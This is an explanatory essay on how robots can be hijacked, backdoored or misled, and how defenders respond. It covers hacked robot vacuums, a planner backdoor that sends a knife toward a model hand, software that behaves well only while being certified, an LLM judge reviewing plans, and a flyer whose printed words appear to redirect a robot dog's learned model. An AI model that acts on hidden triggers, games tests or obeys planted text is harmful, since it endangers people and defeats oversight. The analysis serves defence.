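A robot standing on the wrong spot has d = 0 and scores about 0.08. One metre away, it already scores more than 0.999. The program carried out the action with the highest total score, provided the best and worst actions' scores differed by more than 0.2.

In the helpful version, the total was the score of the "human". When the "human" walked towards the wrong spot, the assistant waved and pointed to the right one, and the "human" changed course. Otherwise the assistant did not interfere.

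The researchers then changed one line to make a competitive version, in which the total was the assistant's own score, so the assistant went to the right spot itself. It got in the way if the "human" was heading there too, but let the "human" carry on and lose if it had chosen the wrong spot.

In the aggressive version, the total was the score of the "human" with a minus sign in front. The assistant now misdirected a "human" who was about to win and did nothing for one who was about to lose. It made no attempt to win the game itself. The effect of the minus sign is easy to follow if the two spots are at least a metre apart:

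| The "human" heads for | Assistant's action | Where the "human" ends up | Helpful total | Aggressive total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong spot | Nothing | Wrong spot | 0.08 | −0.08 |
| Wrong spot | Points to right spot | Right spot | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Right spot | Nothing | Right spot | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| Right spot | Points to wrong spot | Wrong spot | 0.08 | −0.08 |

The prediction step is identical in all three versions, so the aggressive assistant needs the same information about a person as the helpful one does.

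The competitive version also has a small, unintended flaw of the kind that makes robots hard to predict. Its score depends on how far the assistant is from the wrong spot, not on whether it reaches the right one. If the assistant starts a metre from the wrong spot, standing still earns more than 0.999. It still walks to the right spot, as the researchers wanted, but gains less than a thousandth by doing so.

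The experiment demonstrates the attack but doesn't measure how often such an attack would succeed. The published traces show three repetitions of each situation, and the person who changed the line had access to the whole program. The "human" followed the pointing because the researchers assumed it would.

### The argument against ethical robots

Vanderelst and Winfield conclude that there are serious doubts about building ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

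1. To make ethical decisions, a robot must be able to predict how its actions affect people, and must have information about what those people want.
2. The same abilities can serve to harm people, and a small change is enough to redirect them.
3. Makers, users or hackers may make that change, and technical protection will not reliably stop them.
4. Explicit ethical rules make a robot easier to turn into a weapon than it would be without them.
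5. In safety-critical robots, this added risk is grave enough to put the benefits in doubt.
6. Therefore, it is doubtful whether designers should build ethical decision-making into such robots.

A robot may not need much information about people to treat them decently. The delivery cart stops for everyone without predicting what anyone wants. Vanderelst and Winfield have harder cases in mind, such as a car that must hit one of two people. That is fair, but designers could use simple rules wherever these are enough, as they are in most situations a robot faces.

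The claim that a small change is enough to corrupt an ethical robot rests on a robot whose ethical choices all depend on one number, so putting a minus sign in front of that number reverses them all. A vision-language-action model has no such number, and a robot that weighs ten separate rules might become erratic and useless before it became harmful. The paper claims that people can "always" corrupt the machinery of an ethical robot, but one program is weak evidence for that. A weaker version of the concern still holds, because an attacker could exploit a robot's detailed information about what upsets its owner.

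In Robohub's *The dark side of ethical robots* (2016), Winfield proposed protecting robots by requiring them to get a cryptographic "ticket" from a secure server before using their ethical functions. Two years later, he and Vanderelst wrote that the most determined hackers would steal the keys. No doubt some would, but we should judge this protection as we judge online banking, by how often thefts happen and how much damage they do.

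Vanderelst and Winfield understate the importance of what the robot does when the check fails. In an earlier version of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (2016), they suggested that a failed check would disable the robot. In the published version, it disables only the ethics, and the robot keeps operating. An attacker could then remove the ethics by blocking the connection, without stealing a key. Under the earlier design, the same attacker could halt a whole fleet.

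I think most engineers would agree that the weakest premise is that explicit ethics makes a robot easier to weaponise. Vanderelst and Winfield argue that it concentrates the robot's behaviour in a few rules, which an attacker can change. They don't compare such a robot with one that lacks these rules. Anyone who can rewrite the software of a driverless car with no ethical rules can still use its steering, motor and pedestrian detection to hit someone. Concentrating the rules also helps defenders, who have less to guard and can more easily check whether anything has changed.

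Nobody has the numbers needed to tell whether the risk outweighs the benefits. Suppose ethical decision-making in a fleet of cars would prevent 50 serious injuries a year, and a successful attack on its rules would cause 5,000. The feature is then worth having as long as it raises the yearly probability of such an attack by less than 1 percentage point. In 2016, Winfield thought the benefits far outweighed the risks. By 2018, when Robohub published *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, he was no longer sure. The experiment was the same, but he had changed his estimate of the danger, and reasonable people could still hold his earlier one.

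The argument therefore supports a more modest conclusion than the paper's. Designers should not let a single editable preference control a powerful machine, and they should keep the safety filter separate from it. A filter that limits speed near people would still work if somebody reversed that preference. But it would not stop a robot from pointing someone to the wrong cup, and much of the harm that people can do with a robot is of this less obvious kind.

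### Spying and theft

The best-documented crimes involving household robots exploit the cameras that cleaning robots carry through the house. On 24 May 2024, Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, heard something like a broken-up radio signal from his robot vacuum cleaner, an Ecovacs Deebot X2. The app showed that a stranger was using the robot's live camera and remote control. Swenson changed his password and restarted the robot. It soon began to move again, and a voice from its speaker shouted racist abuse in front of his 13-year-old son.

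ABC News' *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024) reports two further cases with the same model. On the same day in Los Angeles, someone steered a vacuum after its owner's dog while shouting abuse. Five days later, someone used a vacuum in El Paso to shout racial slurs at its owner late at night until he unplugged it. Both were takeovers because a stranger gave the commands. Nobody knows how many other machines the intruders reached.

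Ecovacs confirmed the intrusion, telling Swenson that an unauthorised person had acquired his account and password. It suggested that the intruder had probably reused a password stolen from another website, and said it had found no breach of its own systems. This explanation is not fully convincing, because a separate PIN should have protected the camera. Two researchers had shown publicly in December 2023 that the PIN check did not work properly. Ecovacs said it had fixed this flaw, but one of the researchers, Dennis Giese, told ABC News that the fix was insufficient.

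The families found out only because the intruders made noise. Swenson kept the vacuum on the same floor as the bathroom where his youngest children showered, and he was glad that the intruder had spoken. A more patient intruder would have said nothing. *Robot vacuum hacked .. photos, camera, audio* (Fell, 2024) describes a demonstration in which ABC journalists, with the owner's consent, silently took photographs through the same model from outside the building. Recorded cases are therefore probably a poor guide to the number of real ones, because victims of silent spying don't know that it happened.

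A larger discovery in 2026 involved no crime. Sammy Azdoufal, an independent engineer, wanted to drive his DJI Romo vacuum with a games controller. According to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*, he accidentally found floor plans and live video from other people's machines. OECD's *Security Flaw in DJI ROMO Robot Vacuums Exposes Thousands to Privacy Breach* (2026), a summary marked as AI-generated, puts the number of affected devices at about 7,000 worldwide and reports that DJI has issued a fix. The case establishes what an intruder could have reached, but not that anyone else reached it before Azdoufal.

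Robot vacuum cleaners can watch and listen, but they can't open a drawer. Fortune (2026), writing about the Romo case, notes that Tesla, Figure and 1X are competing to bring humanoid robots into homes. A thief who took control of one might be able to make it take jewellery from a drawer and leave it on the doorstep, and would then need to visit the house only to collect it.

### Extortion and spoiled products

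An extortionist could disable a company's robots and demand money to restore them. Criminals already do this with ordinary computers, but there seems to be no well-documented case involving robots. In Colledanchise's closest example, which is hypothetical, a repairer hides a device in a robot's camera and uses the footage to blackmail the owners.

Quick recovery protects a company even against an attacker it failed to keep out. If a warehouse loses €5,000 for every hour its robots stand still and needs 48 hours to reinstall their software, the attack costs it €240,000, and it may be tempted to pay a ransom of €120,000. If it can reinstall everything in four hours, it loses only €20,000 and has little reason to pay more than that. A hospital would find it harder to rely on quick recovery, because a patient may be unable to wait four hours for a robot to bring medicine.

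Sabotage of products can be hard to notice. *SoK* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2025), a review of 89 studies on humanoid security, describes laboratory work in which researchers tampered with industrial robot controllers and undermined basic safety properties. An attacker with the same kind of access could make a robot arm weld slightly in the wrong place.

If a saboteur alters a robot arm so that it spoils one part in 50, and the factory inspects one part in 100 at random, each inspected part has a 2 per cent chance of being bad. After 10,000 parts and 100 inspections, the probability that the inspectors have seen no bad part is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent. By then the arm has made about 200 bad parts. Even inspectors who find one may attribute it to wear, since worn arms also lose accuracy.

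These are demonstrations and calculations. Colledanchise mentions that a robot's privileged access could be used to introduce a factory defect in food production, but this too is an illustration, not a recorded crime.

### A machine that behaves well during the test

The clearest real case of fraud by a maker is Volkswagen's. In 2015 the public learned that the company had sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software reduced emissions enough for the car to pass the test, but let it pollute far more in ordinary driving.

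This was possible because official tests have to be repeatable, so the laboratory must put every car through the same fixed schedule. A program that measures how the car is moving can detect that schedule. The software then needs only two ways of running the engine and a rule for switching between them. Cleaning the exhaust thoroughly reduces performance or increases upkeep, so a maker whose cars do it only during the test can sell a more attractive car with the same certificate.

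Volkswagen's own design counts as an alteration when compared with what the company told regulators and buyers, although nobody altered these cars after sale. The design was against the interests of buyers who believed they had a cleaner car, and of everybody who breathed the exhaust. The hidden rule resembles a backdoor in reverse, because the signal switched on the good behaviour instead of the bad.

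Vanderelst and Winfield mention the scandal as a model for what an unscrupulous robot maker might do. For example, a maker could sell delivery robots that give way to pedestrians in the certification hall but push past them in the street, where delays cost money. Even 300 clean runs in the hall would be no evidence of how the robots behave in the street, because their software can distinguish the two settings.

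Vanderelst and Winfield say that no technical steps would reduce the risk from a dishonest maker, and that the main deterrent is the damage to its reputation if it is caught. This is too pessimistic, because inspectors can make detection more likely. If a robot misbehaves on 30 per cent of its ordinary trips, the chance that ten unannounced checks all miss it is less than 3 per cent. Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in most ordinary driving than in official tests, and measurements on the road helped to expose them.

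Inspectors would need about 3,000 checks to be similarly confident of catching a fraud that appears on only one trip in a thousand, but such a fraud would also earn the maker much less. Frauds worth committing therefore tend to be ones that inspectors can catch, if the inspectors work outside the laboratory. An exception is a fraud against a few selected customers. For example, a household robot might recommend the maker's own overpriced detergent only to owners who never compare prices, so an inspector who compared prices would never see the fraud.

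### Deceiving people who trust a robot

The aggressive assistant in the shell game succeeded because its victim always followed its advice, which real people might not do. Two experiments with human participants examined whether a robot can talk people into things that a careful person would refuse.

Booth and colleagues (2017) placed a robot outside a student residence with controlled entry and had it ask passers-by to let it in. People who were alone were much more willing to let it in when it appeared to be delivering food. Aroyo and colleagues (2018) had a humanoid robot help people in a treasure hunt, then tested whether they would reveal personal information to it, follow its suggestions and gamble on its advice.

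The residence experiment is the more worrying of the two for a building's security, because the robot got through the door without a technical attack. But it doesn't show that people trust robots more than strangers. Students also hold doors open for people delivering pizza, so a fair test would compare the robot with a human courier making the same request at the same door. Some passers-by may also have guessed correctly that a talking robot outside a university building was part of a study.

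A robot could still be a better tool for a fraudster than a human accomplice, even if people trusted it no more. The fraudster can stay in another country and send the robot, or fifty copies of it, to door after door until somebody lets one in. If each of 20 people has an independent 10 per cent chance of admitting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent.

Surve and colleagues found that the security of interactions between robots and people was the least developed part of their field, with only a few papers and hardly any tested defences. Recorded cases of real fraud of this kind are also hard to find. The experiments so far support the claim that people can trust robots too much, but they don't show how often criminals will use robots this way.

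### Injury, and what has happened with humanoids

Surve and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they knew of no major, publicly documented cyberattack on a humanoid. In *Nightmare Humanoid Robot Scenario*, Koetsier (2026) reports a test, presented at the robotics conference IROS in October 2026, in which a hacked robot stabbed what he calls a "human" hand. Nobody was hurt. The test is evidence that an attacker can turn a household task with a sharp tool into an assault, but not that anyone has done it to a person.

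Other researchers have taken control of commercially available humanoids. *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), a December round-up by Modern Robotics & A.I., includes a full takeover of a Unitree G1 from nearby, which the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published in August. According to the round-up, makers have fixed only some of the flaws it covers, and the practical risk to most British households is small. That assessment of the risk seems right for now, since most British households don't own a humanoid.

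The best-documented recent case of suspected misuse didn't require hacking. Shortly before midnight on 10 October 2026, a humanoid about 1.2 metres tall approached a 16-year-old girl from behind on a busy street in Cologne, touched her indecently and made sexual movements towards her. CBS News' *Robot allegedly used to grope teen girl seized by German police* reports that the robot's 16-year-old owner and his 19-year-old companion allegedly streamed the scene live and commented on it. Police found the robot in a car boot and seized it along with both suspects' phones, but had not charged either suspect at the time of the report.

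If the two controlled the robot, this was misuse by a permitted user. The owner would not have needed to defeat any security, so better passwords would not have protected the girl. The police were investigating whether someone had steered the robot, programmed its movements in advance or let it act by itself. A police spokesman called the case "new territory for us", according to an Associated Press report relayed in Nigerian Tribune's *Police seize robot that touched buttocks of 16-year-old girl*.

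One of those involved said on TikTok that the robot had bumped into a woman by accident while avoiding a passer-by. A robot might well do that, but CBS News reports that longer videos appear to show the robot making sexual movements after the contact, which avoiding a passer-by is unlikely to explain.

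## How robots can be altered, and how they are protected

The owner of the Cologne robot did not have to break into it, but an outsider who wants to misuse somebody else's robot usually does. He might get in through the wireless link used to set it up, the cloud account behind its app, its software or its stored settings. He might also tamper with the data or models it learned from, or mislead it from outside with false signals and printed words. Some of these routes give complete control of one robot, while others give partial control of thousands. A defence against one route often does not protect against another.

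### Wireless set-up

A new household robot does not have the owner's Wi-Fi password, so the owner has to send it from a phone, often over Bluetooth. During set-up, the robot must therefore accept a message from a phone it has never connected to. If it accepts such messages from anyone at any time, an attacker can use the set-up process to break in even after the owner has finished setting up the robot.

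Researchers found serious flaws of this kind in Unitree's robots twice within a year. IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* reports that in September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a way for an attacker within Bluetooth range to take over two Unitree humanoids, the G1 and H1, and two robot dogs. Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre (2025) explain in *Cybersecurity AI*, a short report on their security audits of the G1, that one discovery affected so many machines because the robots all encrypted their Bluetooth messages with the same secret key.

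Olivier Laflamme's August 2026 finding concerned the G1 EDU, a version of the same humanoid. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry in the flaw catalogue of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, confirms that a nearby attacker needed neither Bluetooth pairing nor a password. The entry covers the robot's built-in software, or firmware, up to version 1.5.2. The work took Laflamme about three months, according to Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026). The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) adds that the Bluetooth route gave full rights on the computer that controls the robot's movement, and that Laflamme found a separate route for someone on a nearby network.

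In both years, the researchers said that a captured robot could capture the next one in range. Laflamme tested this on two robots in one room, which establishes that it can happen but not how far it would go. Suppose each captured robot captures R others on average before somebody repairs it. If R is below 1, an outbreak that starts with one robot reaches on average

1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

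robots. That is 1.25 robots if R is 0.2, and 10 if R is 0.9. If R is 1 or more, the formula no longer sets a limit, and the outbreak may continue until it runs out of vulnerable robots. Very few homes have a second G1 within Bluetooth range, so R is close to zero there. It could be much higher in a showroom or a laboratory with twenty of them.

Unitree released firmware on 1 September 2026 that reportedly blocks the attack, although Modern Robotics & A.I. notes that Laflamme has not checked this himself.

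Ghost Robotics' Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces and security teams use, had no login on an important part of its controls. According to INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2026), anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could watch its cameras, steer it, manage its sensors and trigger its emergency stop. A second flaw let an attacker join the operator's session unnoticed, and a third let an attacker disconnect the operator and keep them from regaining control. INCIBE knew of no fix when it published the advisory on 27 July 2026, and the December round-up still reported none. INCIBE lists all three flaws as unexploited.

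The attacker first has to get onto that Wi-Fi network, so the robot's security depends on the network's. The third flaw is particularly bad because an operator who loses the connection also loses any stop button in the app. A button on the robot's body, or a stop signal over a separate radio link, would still work.

The obvious defence is authentication, or checking who sent a command before obeying it. During set-up, a robot could require someone to press a button on its body, then create a key that no other robot has. This would stop a stranger on the pavement from controlling the robot, but not a burglar standing next to it or a thief with the owner's unlocked phone. The robot also has to process part of a message before it can tell who sent it, so anyone able to send it a message could exploit a programming error in the code that does this.

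### What the G1 sends to its maker

The 2025 audits also examined what data the robot sends out when no one has attacked it. On 9 September 2025, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues recorded ten minutes of the data that a G1 sent to servers in China. Every 300 seconds it sent about 4.5 kilobytes on its battery, posture, joints and running programs. They also found streams of sound and pictures inside the robot, but acknowledged that their inspection could not confirm that these left it. The abstract of the full report, *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), still lists audio and visual data among what the robot transmits, though the recorded messages don't support that.

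They don't rule it out either. The short report gives a rate of about 1.03 megabits per second for the main connection. If the robot sustained that rate for 300 seconds, it would send about 39 megabytes, more than 8,000 times the size of one of the recorded messages. Either the rate was a brief peak, or most of the traffic was something the researchers did not identify. A longer recording could show which explanation is right.

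Another reason for caution about the audits is that Mayoral-Vilches works for Alias Robotics, which develops the AI security program that both reports recommend as a defence. The short report also states that the G1 has "no hardcoded secrets", although the key shared by all the robots is a hardcoded secret. The evidence for the takeovers themselves is stronger, since Unitree changed its cloud service and firmware in 2026 to repair the flaw.

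The researchers also ran their AI program on the G1 itself and had it look for ways to attack Unitree's servers. The servers refused anonymous logins. The researchers then prepared logins with the robot's own credentials but chose not to use them, so they did not show that the attack would work. Still, an intruder could use a robot on a hospital's internal network to look for patient records, so the hospital has reason to treat it like any other computer on that network.

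### Cloud accounts

An attacker who uses Bluetooth has to be near the robot, but a flaw in the maker's servers can expose robots on another continent, as happened with Shark's robot vacuums. Each vacuum had a digital certificate, a file that proves to the server which device is connecting. The server could verify that a certificate was genuine but gave it far too many permissions. A researcher who calls himself tokay0 found that anyone with a certificate taken from one vacuum could send commands to others in the same server region.

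Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that he tested this on two vacuums he had bought. He controlled the second one remotely and, on models with the hardware, accessed the live camera, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. He also watched one region for 24 hours and saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers, of which about 674,000 gave a reply linked to the command feature. That many machines might have been within reach, but he took over only his own. SharkNinja, the maker, fixed the flaw on its servers by 20 July 2026, and there is no public evidence that criminals had used it.

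The Shark server required authentication but did not properly check ownership, so Shark certificates also gave access to other people's robots. DJI's Romo vacuums had a similar flaw, which SlashGear attributes to poor access checks on the server. It says DJI reportedly paid Sammy Azdoufal, who found the flaw by accident, a $30,000 reward. Until July 2026, Unitree's cloud service also gave a robot's secret key to any customer who logged in, even if the robot wasn't theirs.

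An ownership check is simple. The server keeps a list of the robots registered to each account and refuses a command if the robot isn't on it. Owners of Shark robots didn't have to install anything, because the central server that exposed their machines could also protect them all at once. But the check gives no protection if a thief has the owner's password. The list can also be wrong. If a family buys a second-hand vacuum and the seller's account stays registered, the server will still accept the seller as an owner and let him watch their kitchen.

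### Recorded flaws and real attacks

On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched a public database of known weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. Its first analysis, as Modern Robotics & A.I. reports it, used data up to 16 November:

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All records: open to attack over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
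| All records: someone has to touch the hardware | 8 of 1,134 | 0.7% |
| Robot records: open over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot records: possible serious effects on physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |
| Robot records: confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |

Fewer than a quarter of the records are specific to robots, so the 79.1 per cent is not a figure for robots alone. The safety figure is the group's own judgment of what could happen. VicOne, a company that sells security for cars and robots, helped build the database, and the Robotic Hacking Village, an event of the same community, lists VicOne's researchers as its organisers.

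Fewer flaws probably remain open than the low share of confirmed fixes suggests (for AI software, that share was 90 per cent). A maker may repair a flaw without announcing it, or announce a repair that nobody has checked. Even so, some makers don't want to hear about flaws. The security firm IOActive (2026) quotes the exoskeleton maker Hypershell as saying it is "not pursuing vulnerability disclosure reports" at this time. When IOActive reported flaws to six robot makers in 2017, four replied, and two of those promised repairs that never came.

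These records describe ways that someone could get in under certain conditions, not actual attacks. The number of records for a robot also depends on how many people have examined it. Laflamme and a colleague bought a Unitree robot dog with their own money to hack it, which is much harder to do with a machine that isn't on general sale. A robot with no recorded flaws may be very secure, or it may never have been seriously examined.

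Records of software flaws in water companies' equipment can be a poor guide to actual attacks. TechRadar's *'We need to stop confusing compliance with security'* describes an investigation in which Advantech's products had the most critical flaws, but none were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers have used. Unitronics had only two relevant advisories, yet attackers compromised at least 75 of its controllers in about two months, largely because their passwords were missing or had never been changed. The investigators also found 20 exploited flaws that were missing from the official list. A list of software flaws would also not have warned Daniel Swenson about the intruder in his vacuum, if Ecovacs was right that the intruder got in with a reused password.

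Another approach is to count defences. Surve and colleagues matched 39 known attacks against 35 defences, weighted the results by risk, and scored three humanoids (Pepper, the G1 EDU and Digit) at between 39.9 and 79.5 per cent. Mayoral-Vilches objects that such frameworks are premature, because there have been no major public attacks on humanoids to check them against. He argues that people learned how to secure networks from real disasters such as the Morris Worm, a program that spread through the early internet in 1988. The scores do look more exact than the evidence allows. But a major attack would be a harmful way to get better evidence, and makers can learn a good deal from laboratory break-ins, including his own.

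Attacks may also not stay rare. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in another *Cybersecurity AI* paper, argue that generative AI now finds flaws in consumer robots that used to take specialist knowledge to find. They examined lawnmowers, exoskeletons and window cleaners. In one case, according to IOActive, an attacker 70 metres away could switch off a window cleaner's suction while it was working. Alias Robotics again supplied the AI, but Azdoufal also used AI when he came across the Romo flaw without looking for one. Makers can use the same tools to find their flaws first.

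### Software and updates

Someone who can change a robot's software can change nearly everything it does. LeRobot, free software that many developers use to train and run learned policies, had a flaw that let an attacker with network access run code on the computer running the policy, without a login. That computer sends commands to the robot's joints, so the attacker could have moved them. Tech Times' *ICRA 2026 Day 2* (2026) reports that researchers disclosed the flaw in April 2026 and rated its severity between 9.3 and 9.8 out of 10. The developers had written a fix, but by 2 June they had not included it in a stable release. The project's technical lead acknowledged that LeRobot had historically put research before security.

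Software updates repair robots, but attackers can also use them to tamper with robots. Makers can protect updates with digital signatures. The maker first computes a short fingerprint of the update, typically 256 bits long. Changing even one character of the update would produce a completely different fingerprint. The maker then signs the fingerprint with a secret key that it never puts in the robots. Each robot holds only a matching public key, which can verify a signature but not create one. If an attacker alters the update on its way to the robot, the signature no longer matches and the robot does not install the update.

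A valid signature proves only that the update came from someone with the secret key, so a dishonest maker or someone who has stolen the key can still sign a harmful update. An attacker could also send an old, correctly signed update that contains a flaw the maker has since repaired, so robots also need to refuse older versions. A signature check at installation would not have stopped the LeRobot attack, which targeted software that was already running.

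Software fixes also protect only the robots that receive them. GCVE, a public catalogue of software flaws, lists fixed firmware for several Ecovacs vacuums and lawnmowers. Without the fix, an attacker within Bluetooth range could in some cases take complete control of them. A mower that has been offline since the fix was released still has the old firmware.

### Stored settings

An attacker who can change the numbers and small programs that a robot's software reads may not need to replace any of the software. For example, he could set a delivery cart's braking distance to 0.05 metres.

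Laflamme (2026), in *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells*, showed that altering stored data can give an attacker full control of a robot. Owners of Unitree's Go2 robot dog can assemble sequences of actions in a phone app. Laflamme and a colleague altered the sequences saved on the phone, and the robot then ran their code. The case also shows that fixing one vulnerability can leave another. They had first found a more direct attack on an older version of the firmware, and the altered sequences worked on a newer one.

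Encrypting settings does not solve this problem by itself, because encryption hides a file's contents but doesn't prove who wrote it. The G1's configuration files had two layers of encryption. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues broke the outer layer, which again used one key for all the robots, and partly worked out the inner one. A digital signature would show whether the file came from someone with permission to change it.

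The program that reads a setting should also check that its value makes sense. The cart could reject any braking distance below the 0.35 metres it needs to stop, no matter who signed the change. This check would have rejected the 0.05 metre setting, but it would still let a warehouse manager lower the distance to 0.36 metres, which leaves a gap of one centimetre in the worst case and none if the floor is wet.

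### A planner with a backdoor

In the IROS 2026 test in which a robot stabbed a model hand, researchers from Binghamton University in New York State attacked the planner. They used a planner with a backdoor, which responded to a chosen signal by producing a plan that sent the robot's knife to the hand. No other part of the robot had to be faulty, because an arm that carries out plans accurately will also carry out a harmful one.

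A backdoor in a learned model is harder to find than one in ordinary software. Training fits a model to tampered examples as readily as to genuine ones, and the resulting backdoor is spread across the model's parameters, so an engineer cannot search for a suspicious line and delete it. The backdoor could come from the model's supplier, someone who swaps the file before the robot maker downloads it, or someone who contributes training data.

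Training data is especially hard to control because so many people supply it. The online platform where LeRobot's users share recordings had more than 58,000 datasets by June 2026, according to Tech Times. Suppose a developer collects 100,000 recordings, of which 100 are malicious, and inspects 1,000 at random. She has about a 37 per cent chance (0.999^1000) of seeing none of the malicious ones. Even if she sees one, she may mistake it for a clumsy demonstration.

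Ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor, because ordinary requests rarely contain the signal that triggers it. If the signal appears by chance in one request in a million, a test with 10,000 requests has only about a 1 per cent chance of including it. The model will also perform normally in these tests, since it has learned its intended task properly. Testing every possible request is not feasible either. With a vocabulary of just 1,000 words, there are 10^30 sequences of ten words, and a computer that tested a million of them per second would need about 3 × 10^16 years.

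By the earlier rule, 10,000 clean runs allow the developer to be 95 per cent confident that the planner fails in fewer than 0.03 per cent of ordinary requests. That bound does not apply to an attacker, who chooses his requests deliberately. He may know exactly which request will make the planner fail, just as the person who set a lock with a million combinations can open it every time, although a random guess would almost certainly fail.

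Developers can reduce the risk by verifying a model's signature, keeping a record of its training data, and accepting recordings only from people they can identify. These checks catch a swapped file, but a supplier can sign a model in which it has planted a backdoor, and an identifiable contributor can still be malicious. Training the model further on clean recordings may not remove a backdoor, because those recordings do not contain the signal that triggers it and so do not teach the model to respond to that signal differently.

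### Reviewing the plan

Because backdoors are so hard to find, a defender can look for harmful plans instead. PROTEA, a companion defence to the Binghamton attack, uses a language model to check whether a plan is safe before the robot carries it out. This check doesn't depend on identifying the signal that triggers the backdoor, so it should reject a plan to push a knife into a hand whether the plan came from a backdoor, a misheard request or an ordinary mistake.

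Judging whether a plan is safe is hard because it requires an accurate description of the scene, and because steps that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. "Move the knife to the left side of the board" is harmless unless somebody's hand is there. Putting a towel on the hob is harmless, and so is switching on the hob, but a robot that does one after the other may start a fire.

The judge's false alarms matter as much as the harmful plans it catches. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of harmful plans and wrongly rejects 2 per cent of harmless ones. If a robot makes 100 plans a day, the judge will reject about two harmless plans daily, or 730 a year. If an attacker causes one harmful plan that year, the owner will probably have learned to press "continue" long before then. One remedy is to review only plans that involve something sharp, hot or heavy. With three of those a day, the owner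 would see about 22 false alarms a year and might still read them. But the robot would then need a reliable way to recognise dangerous plans, which is part of the judge's job.

The judge should also come from a different supplier than the planner, since otherwise both may have the same backdoor. A vision-language-action model that goes directly from images to movements produces no plan in words for the judge to review.

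### False signals and printed words

Even if a robot's software and model are sound and its owner is careful, attackers can still mislead it through its sensors. Surve and colleagues describe how attacks on lidar, which measures distance with laser light, progressed from simple interference to making false objects appear at chosen distances. Other attacks give voice commands using sounds that people cannot hear.

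Defenders have made more progress against sensor deception than in most other areas. They can compare several sensors, and compare each measurement with the one before, since a wall does not move two metres in a tenth of a second. If a delivery cart's lidar shows three metres of free floor and its camera shows a wall at 0.6 metres, the cart can use the smaller distance. This makes it much harder for an attacker to drive the cart into a wall, but easier to stop it by faking a nearby obstacle to either sensor. That trade-off is acceptable for a cart in a corridor but not for a robot carrying urgent medicine. Surve and colleagues note that researchers usually test such defences against one attack at a time, not against someone who deceives the lidar and the camera together.

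A newer problem is that words in a robot's surroundings can change its behavior. iThome's *當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* (2026) reports a demonstration by VicOne at a security conference in Taiwan. VicOne's researchers had trained a robot dog with a vision-language-action model to make a heart gesture at a picture of a smiling woman and a fighting pose at a picture of a boxer. When they put a flyer with words about fighting in front of the woman's picture, the dog raised its fists.

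The demonstration is striking, but it does not establish that the flyer's words changed the dog's response. The flyer also changed the picture, and a model trained on two responses might give either of them to something unfamiliar. Showing the dog a flyer about gardening would help to test whether the words mattered. VicOne also sells protection against such attacks. The concern is still reasonable, because a model that has learned to follow written instructions may not distinguish its owner's words from words on a wall.

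A designer could have the robot accept instructions only from authenticated people and treat any text it sees as information. But an owner may reasonably say "follow the recipe on that card", and the robot would then have to judge which instructions on the card belong to the recipe. If someone has written on the card that the cook should unlock the front door, most people would see that this is not part of making soup, but designers cannot yet rely on a model to do so.

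### A safety controller out of the attacker's reach

An independent safety controller is useful when all these defences have failed. It does the same job as a safety filter, but it runs on a separate computer with its own sensors and has final control over the motors. This separation is essential. Laflamme's Bluetooth route gave an attacker full rights on the G1 EDU's movement computer, so he could have switched off any filter that ran there. For the same reason, nobody should be able to change the controller's software over the network. The software can be small, which makes it easier for engineers to prove that it works.

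Surve and colleagues recommend hard limits like this together with automatic recovery. In the delivery cart, a controller that measures distance and cuts the speed could prevent most collisions even if a stranger had taken over everything else.

The controller can enforce only limits that its designers can state and its sensors can check. A hand moving at 10 centimetres per second is fairly harmless when empty, but not when it holds a knife. To apply a stricter limit when the hand holds a knife, the controller would need a camera and probably a learned model, both of which have weaknesses of their own. Speed limits also wouldn't stop a robot from filming a family in its bathroom.

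An attacker can also use the limits to harm the people they protect, without touching the robot's software. Suppose a humanoid's controller is designed to make it back away from anyone who comes too close. Someone who knows this can walk towards the robot until it steps backwards down a flight of stairs, where a child may be standing.

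## Telling a malfunction from an attack

Observers usually can't tell from a robot's strange movements whether somebody has tampered with it. In early September 2026, a video from an electronics shop in Saratov, Russia, went viral. In it, a customer offers his hand to the shop's humanoid robot, Syoma, and pushes it when it doesn't respond. The robot advances on him, swinging its arms and kicking, until staff grab it and switch it off. El Periódico's *La verdad detrás del vídeo viral de un robot que ataca* (2026) reports no injuries and says the recording isn't enough to determine what caused the movements or whether the robot reacted autonomously.

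Even the date of the incident is uncertain. Mint's *Russian store robot video viral* says the shop posted the video on 31 August, but Aktuálně.cz's *Choval se jako opilý. Robot napadl zákazníka, rval se i s personálem* quotes a Wednesday post that places the incident on the previous day, which would be 1 September.

### What could have moved the robot

Mint lists a balancing response, a faulty orientation sensor, remote control and a staged promotion as possible explanations. ENTER.CO's *Robot humanoide es empujado por un cliente y parece responder con patadas* adds a programmed routine. Neither mentions tampering, but the video doesn't rule it out. Records from inside the robot could separate most of these explanations:

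| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Balance recovery | The balance software reacts within a fraction of a second of the push and stops once the robot is steady |
| Faulty orientation sensor | The measured tilt disagrees with the joint angles and camera images |
| Programmed routine | A stored sequence contains the same movements, and a command started it |
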